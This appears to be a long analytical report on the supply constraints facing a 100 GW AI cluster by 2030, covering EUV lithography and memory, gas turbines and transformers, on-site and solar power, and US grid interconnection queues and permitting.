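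Patel's 75 wafers an hour may be too low. ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives ratings of 230 wafers an hour for current tools and 260 for a model due in 2027. Ratings tend to be best cases, and many installed tools are older and slower. But Patel says that, for simplicity, he ignored improvements in speed, and ASML sells upgrades for tools already in fabs. If the average tool reached two-thirds of the current rating, the ceiling would be about twice as high.

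The row on power shows a weakness in measuring chip supply in gigawatts. More efficient chips reduce the number of gigawatts the factories can supply, even though the chips do the same work. Conversely, AI processors now draw about one watt per square millimetre, and Dylan Patel thinks that doubling this might yield only 20% more computing, although the same wafers would then draw nearly twice as many gigawatts. Older fabs could also add gigawatts more easily than computing. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked why TSMC's 7-nanometre lines couldn't make AI chips again. Dylan Patel replied that they might, if demand became desperate enough, but that the loss in performance would be far greater than a comparison of individual chips implies, because large models run across hundreds of chips and lose speed whenever data passes between them.

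All these figures hold only if Taiwan's fabs keep working. Patel thinks Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 GW a year if those fabs stopped.

### Why ASML cannot simply double its output

An EUV tool sells for $300–400 million, and Patel describes it as the most complicated machine that people make in any volume. It has four main parts, each with its own supply chain:

- The light source, from San Diego, fires a laser three times at each falling droplet of tin, which then gives off EUV light.
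- The optics, mainly from the German company Zeiss, consist of about 18 curved mirrors per tool. Tiny defects in their coatings can ruin the image.
- The reticle stage, from Connecticut, carries the mask and accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity.
- The wafer stage moves in the opposite direction just as fast. The two have to stay aligned so precisely that successive layers land within about three nanometres of each other.

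Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and says nobody could quickly train many more. More than 10,000 firms contribute to ASML's tools, counting suppliers of suppliers. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months.

Even so, ASML has already raised its plans beyond Patel's figures. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV tools at about 65 that year, with a 30% increase planned for 2027 and another 30% under study for 2028. If the second increase builds on the first, capacity would reach about 110 in 2028, a level Patel didn't expect before 2030. ASML told analysts that it needs no new clean rooms of its own for these increases. By October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the two increases would still not meet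 demand and that ASML was looking for ways to do more, especially from 2028.

Faster growth at ASML raises the total only slowly, because most of the tools that will be running in 2030 already exist or will ship in the next two years. Fabs would have about 860 tools at the end of 2030 (the figure in the table) if ASML's output kept growing by 30% a year after 2028, and about 750 if it stayed at 110 a year.

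ASML has missed a target like this before. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025. Fouquet says 65 tools in 2026 would be over 50% more than the year before, so ASML shipped no more than about 43 in 2025. Weak demand may be part of the reason, since memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs.

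### Clean rooms and cautious chipmakers

Until about 2028, a shortage of clean-room space will limit chip production more than a shortage of EUV tools. The tools have to be installed in clean rooms, where the air is replaced about every three seconds to remove particles. A fab takes two to three years to build, Patel estimates, while a data centre can take less than one. Memory makers started new fabs only after prices rose, so Patel expects little new space for memory before late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, Micron has bought an existing fab in Taiwan, and TSMC is moving some steps of its 3-nanometre process into other buildings.

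Chipmakers could have started earlier, but they had sensible reasons to wait. Situational Awareness puts a large TSMC fab at about $20 billion. Its owner has to commit that money years before the first sale, and a half-empty fab costs almost as much as a full one. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes the memory industry's past as a series of booms and busts. Patel also says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary central processors, whose sales grow steadily, before makers of AI chips.

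This caution grows along the supply chain. AI companies know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and according to Patel, some firms further down prepare for only half. The 3.5 EUV tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so its buyer would gladly pay more for the tools. But ASML and Zeiss bear the loss if they expand and the demand disappears.

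Customers can take over some of that risk. Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel. When Google asked for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Commitments like Nvidia's have since become more common. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) quotes Fouquet saying that chipmakers' long-term contracts have convinced them that demand will exceed supply through at least 2028. They are bringing forward new fabs, and some want to order EUV tools for 2030. Chipmakers are now much less reluctant to build, but a fab started in late 2026 will open between late 2028 and late 2029, leaving only a year or so to produce chips for a cluster due in 2030.

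### Memory, and who goes without

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard DRAM, according to The Decoder, and the newest version, HBM4, needs even more. Each extra bit of HBM therefore takes up wafer area that could have held roughly three or more bits of memory for phones and computers.

AI companies can't easily switch to ordinary DRAM. A processor connects to its memory along its edges, which have limited room. By Patel's figures, one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second over about 13 millimetres of edge, while ordinary DRAM would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space. With a twentieth of the data or less, the processor would sit idle much of the time. A newer design, 3D DRAM, could greatly increase the bits made per EUV pass, but manufacturers don't expect it before the end of the decade, and they would have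 to refit their fabs to make it.

Patel estimates that phone memory has gone from $3–4 to about $12 per gigabyte, which adds about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Storage chips add perhaps another $50. PC buyers face the same price increases. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins and fewer long-term contracts, and SemiAnalysis' analysts in Asia report that Xiaomi and Oppo have halved their production of low-end and mid-range models. In March 2026, Patel projected that world smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, though such a collapse would be extraordinary.

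The memory shortage can only partly correct itself. Consumer devices still take more than half of all memory, but the cheap phones that disappear from the market first contain the least, so halving the number of phones frees much less than half of their memory. Robots would add to the competition because each would need its own advanced chips. Patel expects memory prices to double or triple again. Memory makers are investing heavily and accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026.

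### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 most forecasters thought that power would run short before chips. Epoch AI studied that year whether AI training could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and found that power would probably be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. Wafers seemed plentiful, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. Chip production was limited by HBM, which was nearly sold out until 2026, and by packaging, where TSMC was doubling its capacity within a year to about 34,000 wafers a month.

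Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow by 30–100% a year. It allowed for one company owning 10–40% of them and using most of its share for training. In the median case, a single training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median equals the number of chips in Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster, but with expected efficiency gains those chips would draw far less than 100 GW.

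The study assumed that AI would take about 20% of advanced wafers through 2030, and treated AI dominating TSMC's newest processes as an unlikely scenario. AI already dominates the 3-nanometre lines. Patel thinks packaging capacity has become easier to expand than wafer production, but Enverus still calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck.

Aschenbrenner also considered chips a smaller constraint than power. Situational Awareness calculates that TSMC's entire advanced chip output for 2024 would have been enough for the trillion-dollar cluster. To meet world demand for AI chips in 2030, TSMC would need dozens of new fabs and would have to expand at least twice as fast as it had in the previous five years. Aschenbrenner thought this could be done for over $1 trillion, and that the biggest obstacle might be that TSMC wouldn't try.

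Aschenbrenner was right about TSMC's caution, but his view that power would be a tighter limit than chips looks wrong so far. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that chips were in short supply, not power, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports. In November 2025 he said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025). Patel agrees that chips are now the tighter limit, and thinks American power supply can grow to match. Aschenbrenner's estimate that chips take about a year to arrive held while wafers could be diverted from phones to AI, but growth beyond that has to wait for new fabs.

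### Enough for a fleet, but hardly for one cluster

100 GW of data centres need about 77 GW of chips, with the rest of the power going to cooling and other overhead. Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 GW a year. Even if that pace did not grow, the four years from 2026 to 2029 would supply 80 to 120 GW, so on his figures chip supply would not prevent a worldwide total of 100 GW by 2030.

The answer is less clear under Enverus' forecast. If production grew at a constant rate from the 1.2 GW that Enverus gives for 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, the total over those eight years would be about 69 GW. But production in 2026 would then be only 4.4 GW, which seems low given what companies are spending. At the time of Patel's interview, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $600 billion of capital expenditure for the year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 12 GW, although part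 of it goes towards later years.

A single cluster is much harder to supply, because one buyer gets only part of the chips. If production grows at a constant rate from 25 GW in 2026 to Patel's ceiling of 200 GW in 2030, a company that buys a quarter of it throughout would have about 64 GW of chips at the end of 2029. It would pass 77 GW in the spring of 2030, just in time for Aschenbrenner's date. But AI would need every EUV tool in the world by then, and the company would have to use all its chips for one job, leaving none to serve customers. If AI had only half of the tools in 2030, the same company would reach 77 GW in early 2031, and would still need every chip for that job.

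## Power plants and electrical equipment: can enough be made?

Aschenbrenner expects natural gas to power the 100 GW cluster. He estimates how many wells this would require, how fast crews could drill them, and what the power plants would cost. The gas supply looks feasible even after some corrections to his arithmetic. But the plants now cost about 50% more than he assumed and take roughly twice as long to arrive.

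### Enough gas, with more drilling

When Aschenbrenner wrote Situational Awareness, the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. By his figures, that gas would yield just under 150 GW from ordinary generators, or 250 GW from combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. He calculates that the 100 GW cluster needs about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs, the number then working in the Marcellus, would finish in ten months.

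By Aschenbrenner's own figures, the cluster would need more wells than that. Twelve hundred wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough for 50 GW from generators or 83 GW from combined-cycle plants. Reaching 100 GW would take 2,400 wells with generators or 1,440 with combined-cycle plants, and 40 rigs would need 12 to 20 months to drill them. Replacing the gas that the cluster burns would also take more than the single rig, drilling two wells a month, that he estimates. He assumes that a well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its life, so the cluster would use up 22 to 37 wells a month, and replacing them would take 7 to 12 rigs. Shale wells also lose much of their output early on, so the first years would need even more drilling.

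Gas producers might still be able to supply the cluster. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, and the cluster would need 14 to 24 billion cubic feet a day, a fifth to a third of what American shale fields produced in 2020. Gas companies have also begun to deal directly with data-centre owners. In April 2026 Microsoft reached an agreement with the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 for up to 2.5 GW of electricity for a new site, according to ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин*.

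### How many years of turbines?

Aschenbrenner expected the power plants to be harder than the wells. He put their cost at under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW, and thought a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build. In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel used $1,500 per kilowatt, or $150 billion for 100 GW. Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' American business, said in September 2026 that turbine contracts cost about 20% more than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). Even at $150 billion, the plants would cost only about 3% as much as the data centres they supply, assuming the data centres cost $50 billion per gigawatt.

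Delivery is the greater difficulty. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large gas turbines, and all three have long order books:

- GE Vernova reported that its orders and reserved production slots grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026).
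- Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order in August 2026, after booking 15 GW in one quarter, and quoted lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.
- Mitsubishi had 35 GW of its large models on order in the same month, as Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, reports. Tsukui says the slots for delivery in 2029 and 2030 are tight.

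These figures add up to about 235 GW. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three companies could make 60 GW a year. At that rate, they have about four years of work ahead. The queue is also getting longer. By Mitsubishi's count, buyers worldwide ordered over 100 GW of gas turbines in 2025 and will probably do so again in 2026.

A site that draws 100 GW needs more than 100 GW of turbines. Patel notes that PJM, probably the largest American grid operator, wants about 20% spare capacity and assumes turbines will deliver only 90% of their rated output. With the same allowances, the cluster would need about 133 GW of turbines.

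| Share of the three makers' output that the cluster gets | GW a year | Years to supply 100 GW | Years to supply 133 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Half | 30 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 18 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 9% | 5 | 19 | 25 |

The last row uses data centres' share of Siemens Energy's order backlog. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, puts that share at about €15 billion of €164 billion, according to TASR's *Zisk koncernu Siemens Energy sa viac ako zdvojnásobil* (2026). The share includes grid equipment as well as turbines, and it probably leaves out turbines that utilities order to sell power to data centres. The 60 GW figure is also uncertain because it comes from an interviewer's memory. If it counts only gas turbines, the times in the table would fall by about a third, because a combined-cycle plant gets roughly that much of its power from steam.

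A customer who orders a turbine now also has to wait for the rest of the plant to be built. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume 36 months for the turbine, the fastest delivery that any maker reports, and 42 months to build a combined-cycle plant. Crews can do 70% of the building before the turbine arrives, which leaves about 13 months of work afterward. A plant ordered in November 2026 would therefore open around the end of 2030, a few months after Aschenbrenner's date. Newkirk and colleagues also cite waiting lists of four to seven years for some turbine models.

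Large turbines can help power a cluster in 2030 only if someone has already ordered them. Some AI companies have done so. Patel says Google's 2026 spending includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and that other buyers who foresaw the shortage reserved turbines early and now charge a premium for them.

### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

The blades nearest the flame in a large gas turbine spin in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so specialised foundries cast them from nickel alloys with fine internal channels for cooling air. Aircraft-engine makers need similar castings. Dwarkesh Patel told Dylan Patel that Elon Musk had said the blades for one turbine he had looked at have lead times beyond 2030. This is one buyer's experience with one part, but a turbine can't run without blades, so a shortage of them would limit turbine supply even if factories could assemble more.

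Turbine makers also remember earlier slumps. By Mitsubishi's count, orders in 2025 were the highest since 2000, when a similar boom was about to collapse. Climate policy later made gas turbines look like a declining business. ServerNews reports that the large makers are limiting their investment in case data centres grow less than expected. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines by the 2030 financial year, compared with 2024, for a little over ¥100 billion (about $635 million), or just over 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Mitsubishi hopes to get 30% more output with little new investment, partly by giving different models their own assembly lines so that workers spend less time resetting machines.

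As with ASML, the customer has far more to gain from extra capacity than the supplier does. A shortage can even benefit the supplier. GE Vernova's operating margin rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year, which its finance chief attributed partly to favourable prices and to accepting orders selectively, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

High prices attract competitors. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market. Manufacturers may also be less afraid of a glut. *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, says demand for electricity doesn't depend on data centres alone and the effect would be "limited" if some of the expected demand never came. But a factory that doesn't double its output until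 2030 will have made few of the extra turbines in time for plants that must open that year.

### Transformers and switchgear

A site that takes power from the transmission grid needs large transformers to lower the voltage and high-voltage circuit breakers to cut the current when a fault occurs. A transformer has copper windings around a core that needs grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills align the crystals in this steel so that the core wastes less energy as the magnetic field reverses. Manufacturers build the largest units to order, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand, so few factories can make them and none can raise output quickly.

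*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives approximate lead times for the main equipment.

| Equipment | Lead time in months |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage circuit breakers | 4–6 |
| Battery systems | 9–15 |
| Small gas turbines derived from aircraft engines | 18–24 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12–57 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 |

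Lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to IEA figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). Newkirk and colleagues report that the special steel used in transformers often has a backlog of several years too, so a new transformer factory might still have to wait for material.

The transformers in the design by Ghosh and colleagues can each carry about 300 MW. A 100 GW cluster supplied from the grid would need at least 333 of them, not counting spares or the transformers at the power plants. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. Whether this is enough depends mostly on what share of transformers already goes to AI. If AI took 10% of output today and other customers' purchases stayed constant, a 50% expansion would let AI buy six times as many transformers as it does now.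 If AI took 30%, it could buy only 2.7 times as many.

GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench Group for $9 billion. Trench makes coils and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a high-voltage conductor through a transformer's metal wall. The purchase itself adds no capacity, but Trench's new factory in North Carolina should start making equipment in late 2027 for the highest-voltage American power lines. Some of Trench's supply agreements run into the next decade, according to Asianet Newsable.

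### Building power on site

At least at first, a developer can avoid waiting for large transformers by generating power beside the data centre at a lower voltage. Ghosh and colleagues propose three phases. After about 24 months, batteries and small gas turbines or engines supply the first buildings using only medium-voltage equipment. By month 36, the large transformer and high-voltage breaker are installed and tested. The grid connection follows after 48 to 60 months. The site then keeps some of its generators for emergencies and uses the freed circuits to supply more buildings. The middle phase looks optimistic, because in their own table they list at least 36 months just to obtain the transformer.

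Aeroderivative turbines, which are aircraft engines adapted to drive generators, suit the first phase. The models that Ghosh and colleagues consider produce roughly 30 to 60 MW each, and crews can have some of them ready in a day because they arrive nearly complete. Gas engines, which work like large lorry engines, produce 5 to 18 MW each. The paper describes one combination of six small turbines and 20 engines that produces 340 MW. A 100 GW cluster would need almost 300 such sets, or about 1,800 turbines and 5,900 engines, not counting spares.

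Patel also expects Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade. He thinks the company can expand quickly and that its fuel cells cost only a little more than combined-cycle plants. The cloud company Nebius already runs ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey.

Smaller machines usually cost more per kilowatt. Patel argues that AI companies could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt because electricity is a small part of their costs. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds about $2,600 per chip. Over five years that is about six cents an hour, not counting interest, while Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour. Ordinary businesses would find such prices harder to absorb. Penrod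 reports that Mitsubishi's Ito expects the cost of off-grid power to push even data centres back to the utilities.

Reliability is harder to achieve. A site without a grid connection must keep spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. Training also makes power demand unusually uneven, because thousands of chips start and stop work together, and their power use can jump or fall within milliseconds. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that the turbines in their analysis can change output by only 10–15% a minute. Gas engines can change output much faster, but still not fast enough to follow these swings. The site therefore also needs batteries, which respond in about a tenth of a second. AI companies can also program the chips to change their power use more gradually.

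On-site gas also tends to emit more carbon dioxide. By Aschenbrenner's figures, ordinary generators burn about two-thirds more gas than combined-cycle plants for the same electricity. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a 100 GW cluster running all year would emit about 290 million tonnes with combined-cycle plants and 480 million with generators. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the cluster's effect on the climate.

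### Solar power and the price of waiting

Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines and burn no fuel. Newkirk and colleagues compared them with gas and the grid at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100s, which needs up to about 131 MW including cooling. For each location, they calculated the site's hourly power use from the local climate and the recorded behaviour of training jobs, then searched for the cheapest system of each type that could meet the full load in at least 99% of the hours in a year.

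Two of the four options combine solar panels and batteries. One converts the panels' direct current (DC) into the alternating current (AC) that grids use, while the other keeps everything on DC, which batteries and chips also use. The third option is off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup, and the fourth is a normal grid connection. The study assumes that solar takes two years to build, gas takes four, and a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state.

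The usual way to compare power sources is to divide a project's lifetime costs by its lifetime output, with later years counting for less. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) / electricity delivered

The cost of lost computing is the number of chips times the hours they wait times $2.40, the hourly rent of an H100. For 100,000 chips, each year of delay costs $2.1 billion. The DC solar system in the Permian Basin of West Texas supplies power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the site's electricity would cost about $310 million a year even at constant full load, so a year of delay costs nearly seven times as much as a year of power.

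The grid is generally the cheapest option before counting the cost of delay, but including that cost makes DC solar cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. DC systems are on average 18% cheaper than AC ones, mainly because they waste less power and need no inverters to convert the current.

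The worst run of cloudy days affects the cost of solar far more than total annual sunshine does. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same annual sunlight, but solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. An AI company can save money by accepting occasional shortages. Raising availability from 90% to 99% of hours is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in computing, but raising it to 99.9% isn't worth the cost at any location where that was tested.

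The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of $2.40 an hour, which is right for a company that has already paid for its chips and can't use them elsewhere. A company that can delay buying chips loses only the profit, about $1.00 an hour if Patel's cost of $1.40 is right. Newkirk and colleagues find that the grid and DC solar tie at a median value of $1.61, so at $1.00 the grid would beat solar in most places. They argue that $2.40 is probably too low for companies that train their own leading models. But chips are now scarcer than power, as the previous section showed, and a company short of chips is less likely to leave them idle at an unfinished site.

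The study may also underestimate gas power. It assumes any gas plant takes at least three years, while Ghosh and colleagues allow 18 to 24 months for small turbines, and it doesn't model gas engines or fuel cells. Its assumptions about DC power are optimistic, since some of the safety equipment is not yet on the market and most electricians know AC systems.

A two-year schedule for a 131 MW site also doesn't show that anyone could build 100 GW in two years. In a sunny place, solar panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so the cluster would need at least 400 GW of panels, before allowing for losses or cloudy weather. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover about 6,750 square kilometres, slightly more than the state of Delaware.

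Some backers want to move the computers to orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel relays Musk's argument that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth, and that chips rarely fail after an initial period. Dylan Patel doubts that the move will make sense before 2030. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation, and some have to go back to the manufacturer. Operators could test the chips on the ground, but if dismantling and launching them took another six months, the chips would lose a tenth of a five-year working life. Connecting them would also be difficult, because links between Starlink satellites now carry 100 gigabits a second, less than a single chip can use in a cluster on the ground. Orbit would mainly save on electricity, which is a small part of the cost, and it would not ease the chip shortage.

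### Many suppliers or a few bottlenecks?

Patel thinks the United States can find the power because it can draw on many kinds of equipment. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled generators and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. Patel expects several technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each, and he expects about half of new data-centre capacity to use on-site power by the end of the decade. He also notes that much of the grid's capacity is needed only on the hottest days. He estimates that data centres could use another 20% of the grid, or about 200 GW, if batteries or rarely used gas plants covered those peaks. Song and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 76 GW, which assumes that new users reduce their demand slightly when the grid is under strain.

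Bousso (2026), an energy columnist at Reuters, expects turbine shortages, regulation and slow grid expansion to hold AI back. He cites the consultancy Cleanview, which found 46 American data centres planning their own power plants, mostly gas-fired, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. He argues that many will struggle to find turbines. The grid operator PJM has warned that it could be short of generating capacity as early as 2027. The IEA considers about a fifth of the world's planned data-centre construction at risk of delay because of waits for grid connections. It says yearly spending on grids must rise by 50% from $400 billion to meet demand through 2030.

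Bousso's evidence is strongest for large turbines and grid connections, and Patel largely accepts it. They disagree mainly over whether the supply of substitutes can grow fast enough. Patel's hundreds of gigawatts are orders, which could take years to fill. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which makes small and medium-sized turbines, already has about five years of orders, according to ITHome. But the IEA's warning implies that about four-fifths of planned construction isn't at such risk. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, which would be impossible if the shortages were as severe as Bousso fears.

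A worldwide fleet can use all these sources at once, and part of it is already running. A single cluster that relied on large gas turbines would need 133 GW of them, more than half of what the three main makers have on order or reserved. Its owner would have a better chance of getting enough power by spreading the chips across many smaller sites, each using whatever equipment could arrive first, as long as the chips at all the sites could still work on the same job.

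## Grid connections, permits and local consent: how long the waits are

A developer that has ordered its chips, turbines and transformers still needs permission to build and, in most cases, a grid connection. In the United States, getting these can take several years, much longer than building the data centre. Procedure accounts for between about a quarter and a little over half of the wait, depending on the project, and most of the rest is spent building lines and waiting for equipment. Aschenbrenner's description of the barriers as "entirely self-made" is therefore too strong, though a determined government could save a year or two per site.

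### From application to power

*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) describes the steps for connecting a large new electricity user to the grid in Texas, where ERCOT operates most of the grid. Other regions differ in detail but follow roughly the same order.

1. The developer applies to the local transmission company. Under rules that the state proposed in March 2026, it must show that it controls the site and put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW data centre.
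2. Engineers study how the new demand would change the flow of power across the network, and which lines and substations would need upgrading.
3. The developer signs a contract and pays towards the upgrades. Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of 2025, makes large users cover most of the upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.
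4. ERCOT reviews any large transmission project that the site requires, and the transmission company builds it.
5. ERCOT checks that the grid will remain stable and approves the site for switching on, which engineers call energization.

The studies in step 2 became the worst delay. ERCOT used to study each site separately. Whenever another project applied in the same part of the network, the earlier results became invalid, and every site that had not yet switched on had to be studied again. Passing a study did not reserve capacity, so this could happen repeatedly and add years. ERCOT had designed the process for 40 to 50 large users at a time, according to Utility Dive, but received 225 new requests in 2025 by mid-November. It changed its rules on 15 December that year, and within days ERCOT (2025) described the new rules as "already insufficient".

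ERCOT's replacement is a batch study. About every six months, ERCOT would study all recent applications together and reserve capacity for those it approves. State regulators approved the process for sites above 75 MW on 18 June 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. A site can get part of its power early. In an example from Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*, a developer asks for 500 MW and ERCOT offers 100 MW until new lines are ready.

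### What 226 GW of requests can show

In December 2025, Kristi Hobbs, who runs system planning at ERCOT, told its board that large users were asking to connect about 226 GW, up from 63 GW a year earlier. Data centres made up about 73% of the total (Hobbs, 2025, *System Planning and Weatherization Update*). The most the Texas grid has ever supplied at one moment is a little over 90 GW. The requests had grown to about 410 GW by late March 2026 and to 474 GW by August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

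Much of this demand will never arrive. A company that wants one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) reports that many industry experts suspect AI companies of doing this. Applications from large users have also lacked the standard disclosures that power plants must make. Senate Bill 6 now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within Texas, but not those in other states. Hobbs and Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, have both said they do not expect all the requests to materialise.

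Little of ERCOT's queue has turned into electricity use. In March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of large users for switching on, about 4% of the 226 GW, and had observed 3.9 GW in operation, about 2%, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). (The slide dates the 3.9 GW figure to March 2025, apparently a misprint.) Most of the other requests were less than a year old, so it is too early to tell from them how long a typical data centre waits or how many will drop out.

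Signed commitments are a better guide to future demand than requests. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL 2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas transmission company, had requests from large users totaling over 180 GW in its queue in May. Georgia Power had over 15 GW from large users that had committed to taking its service. Committed users can still be late, but they have more to lose by withdrawing.

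### How long power plants wait

The best national record of waiting times covers power plants, which go through a similar process to data centres. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) summarises LBNL's latest data. At the end of 2025, about 8,200 projects were waiting, with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW, more than that of all the country's existing power plants. The median time from request to operation was 5.2 years for plants that opened in 2024 or 2025, compared with less than two years for those that opened between 2000 and 2007.

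Of the power plant capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 76% had been withdrawn and 10% was still waiting. If 13% of the 226 GW requested in Texas were built, that would be about 29 GW. The share for data centres may be higher, because their owners are richer and more impatient than most solar developers, or lower, because duplicate requests seem to be so common.

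The median wait excludes projects whose developers gave up, even after six years, and projects that are still waiting. It also combines the time for studies with the time for construction. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports LBNL figures showing that the studies and agreements took an average of 33 months in 2010 and 56 months in 2023. They took less time in Texas, partly because federal connection procedures do not apply there.

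Waiting times in the queue for power plants have recently begun to fall. Developers withdrew 733 GW of projects in 2025 and another 245 GW in the first half of 2026, which left 1,919 GW at the end of June, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Federal reforms that took effect in 2024 may have helped by requiring larger deposits and penalising late withdrawals, but LBNL's *Queued Up* (2026) says it is too early to measure their full effect.

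The evidence on data-centre delays is mostly opinion. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules their developers count on.

### Transmission lines and environmental reviews

When existing lines can't carry the extra power, a site has to wait for new ones. A transmission company first shows the grid operator that a new line is needed. State regulators then judge the need, cost and route before the company acquires the land and builds the line. A line through several states usually needs approval from each.

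In December 2025, Oncor applied to build a 180-mile, very-high-voltage (765-kilovolt) power line in West Texas. It expected a decision by June 2026 and power by December 2028. On that schedule, regulatory review takes six of the 36 months, and land, equipment and construction take the other 30. The 36 months exclude earlier planning, which can change a project considerably. Oncor proposed another project near Dallas at $1.2 billion, but the version ERCOT recommended after its own review would cost $2.9 billion (ERCOT, 2026).

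A line that crosses federal land also needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. If the responsible agency expects only minor effects, the project may qualify for an exemption or a short assessment. If the effects could be major, the agency asks the public what to study, publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes comments, and issues a final version before deciding whether to approve the line. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that these statements took a median of 3.5 years between 2010 and 2018. A 2023 law set a two-year limit, and by 2024 the median was close to that. Opponents can still sue after approval, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies in such cases.

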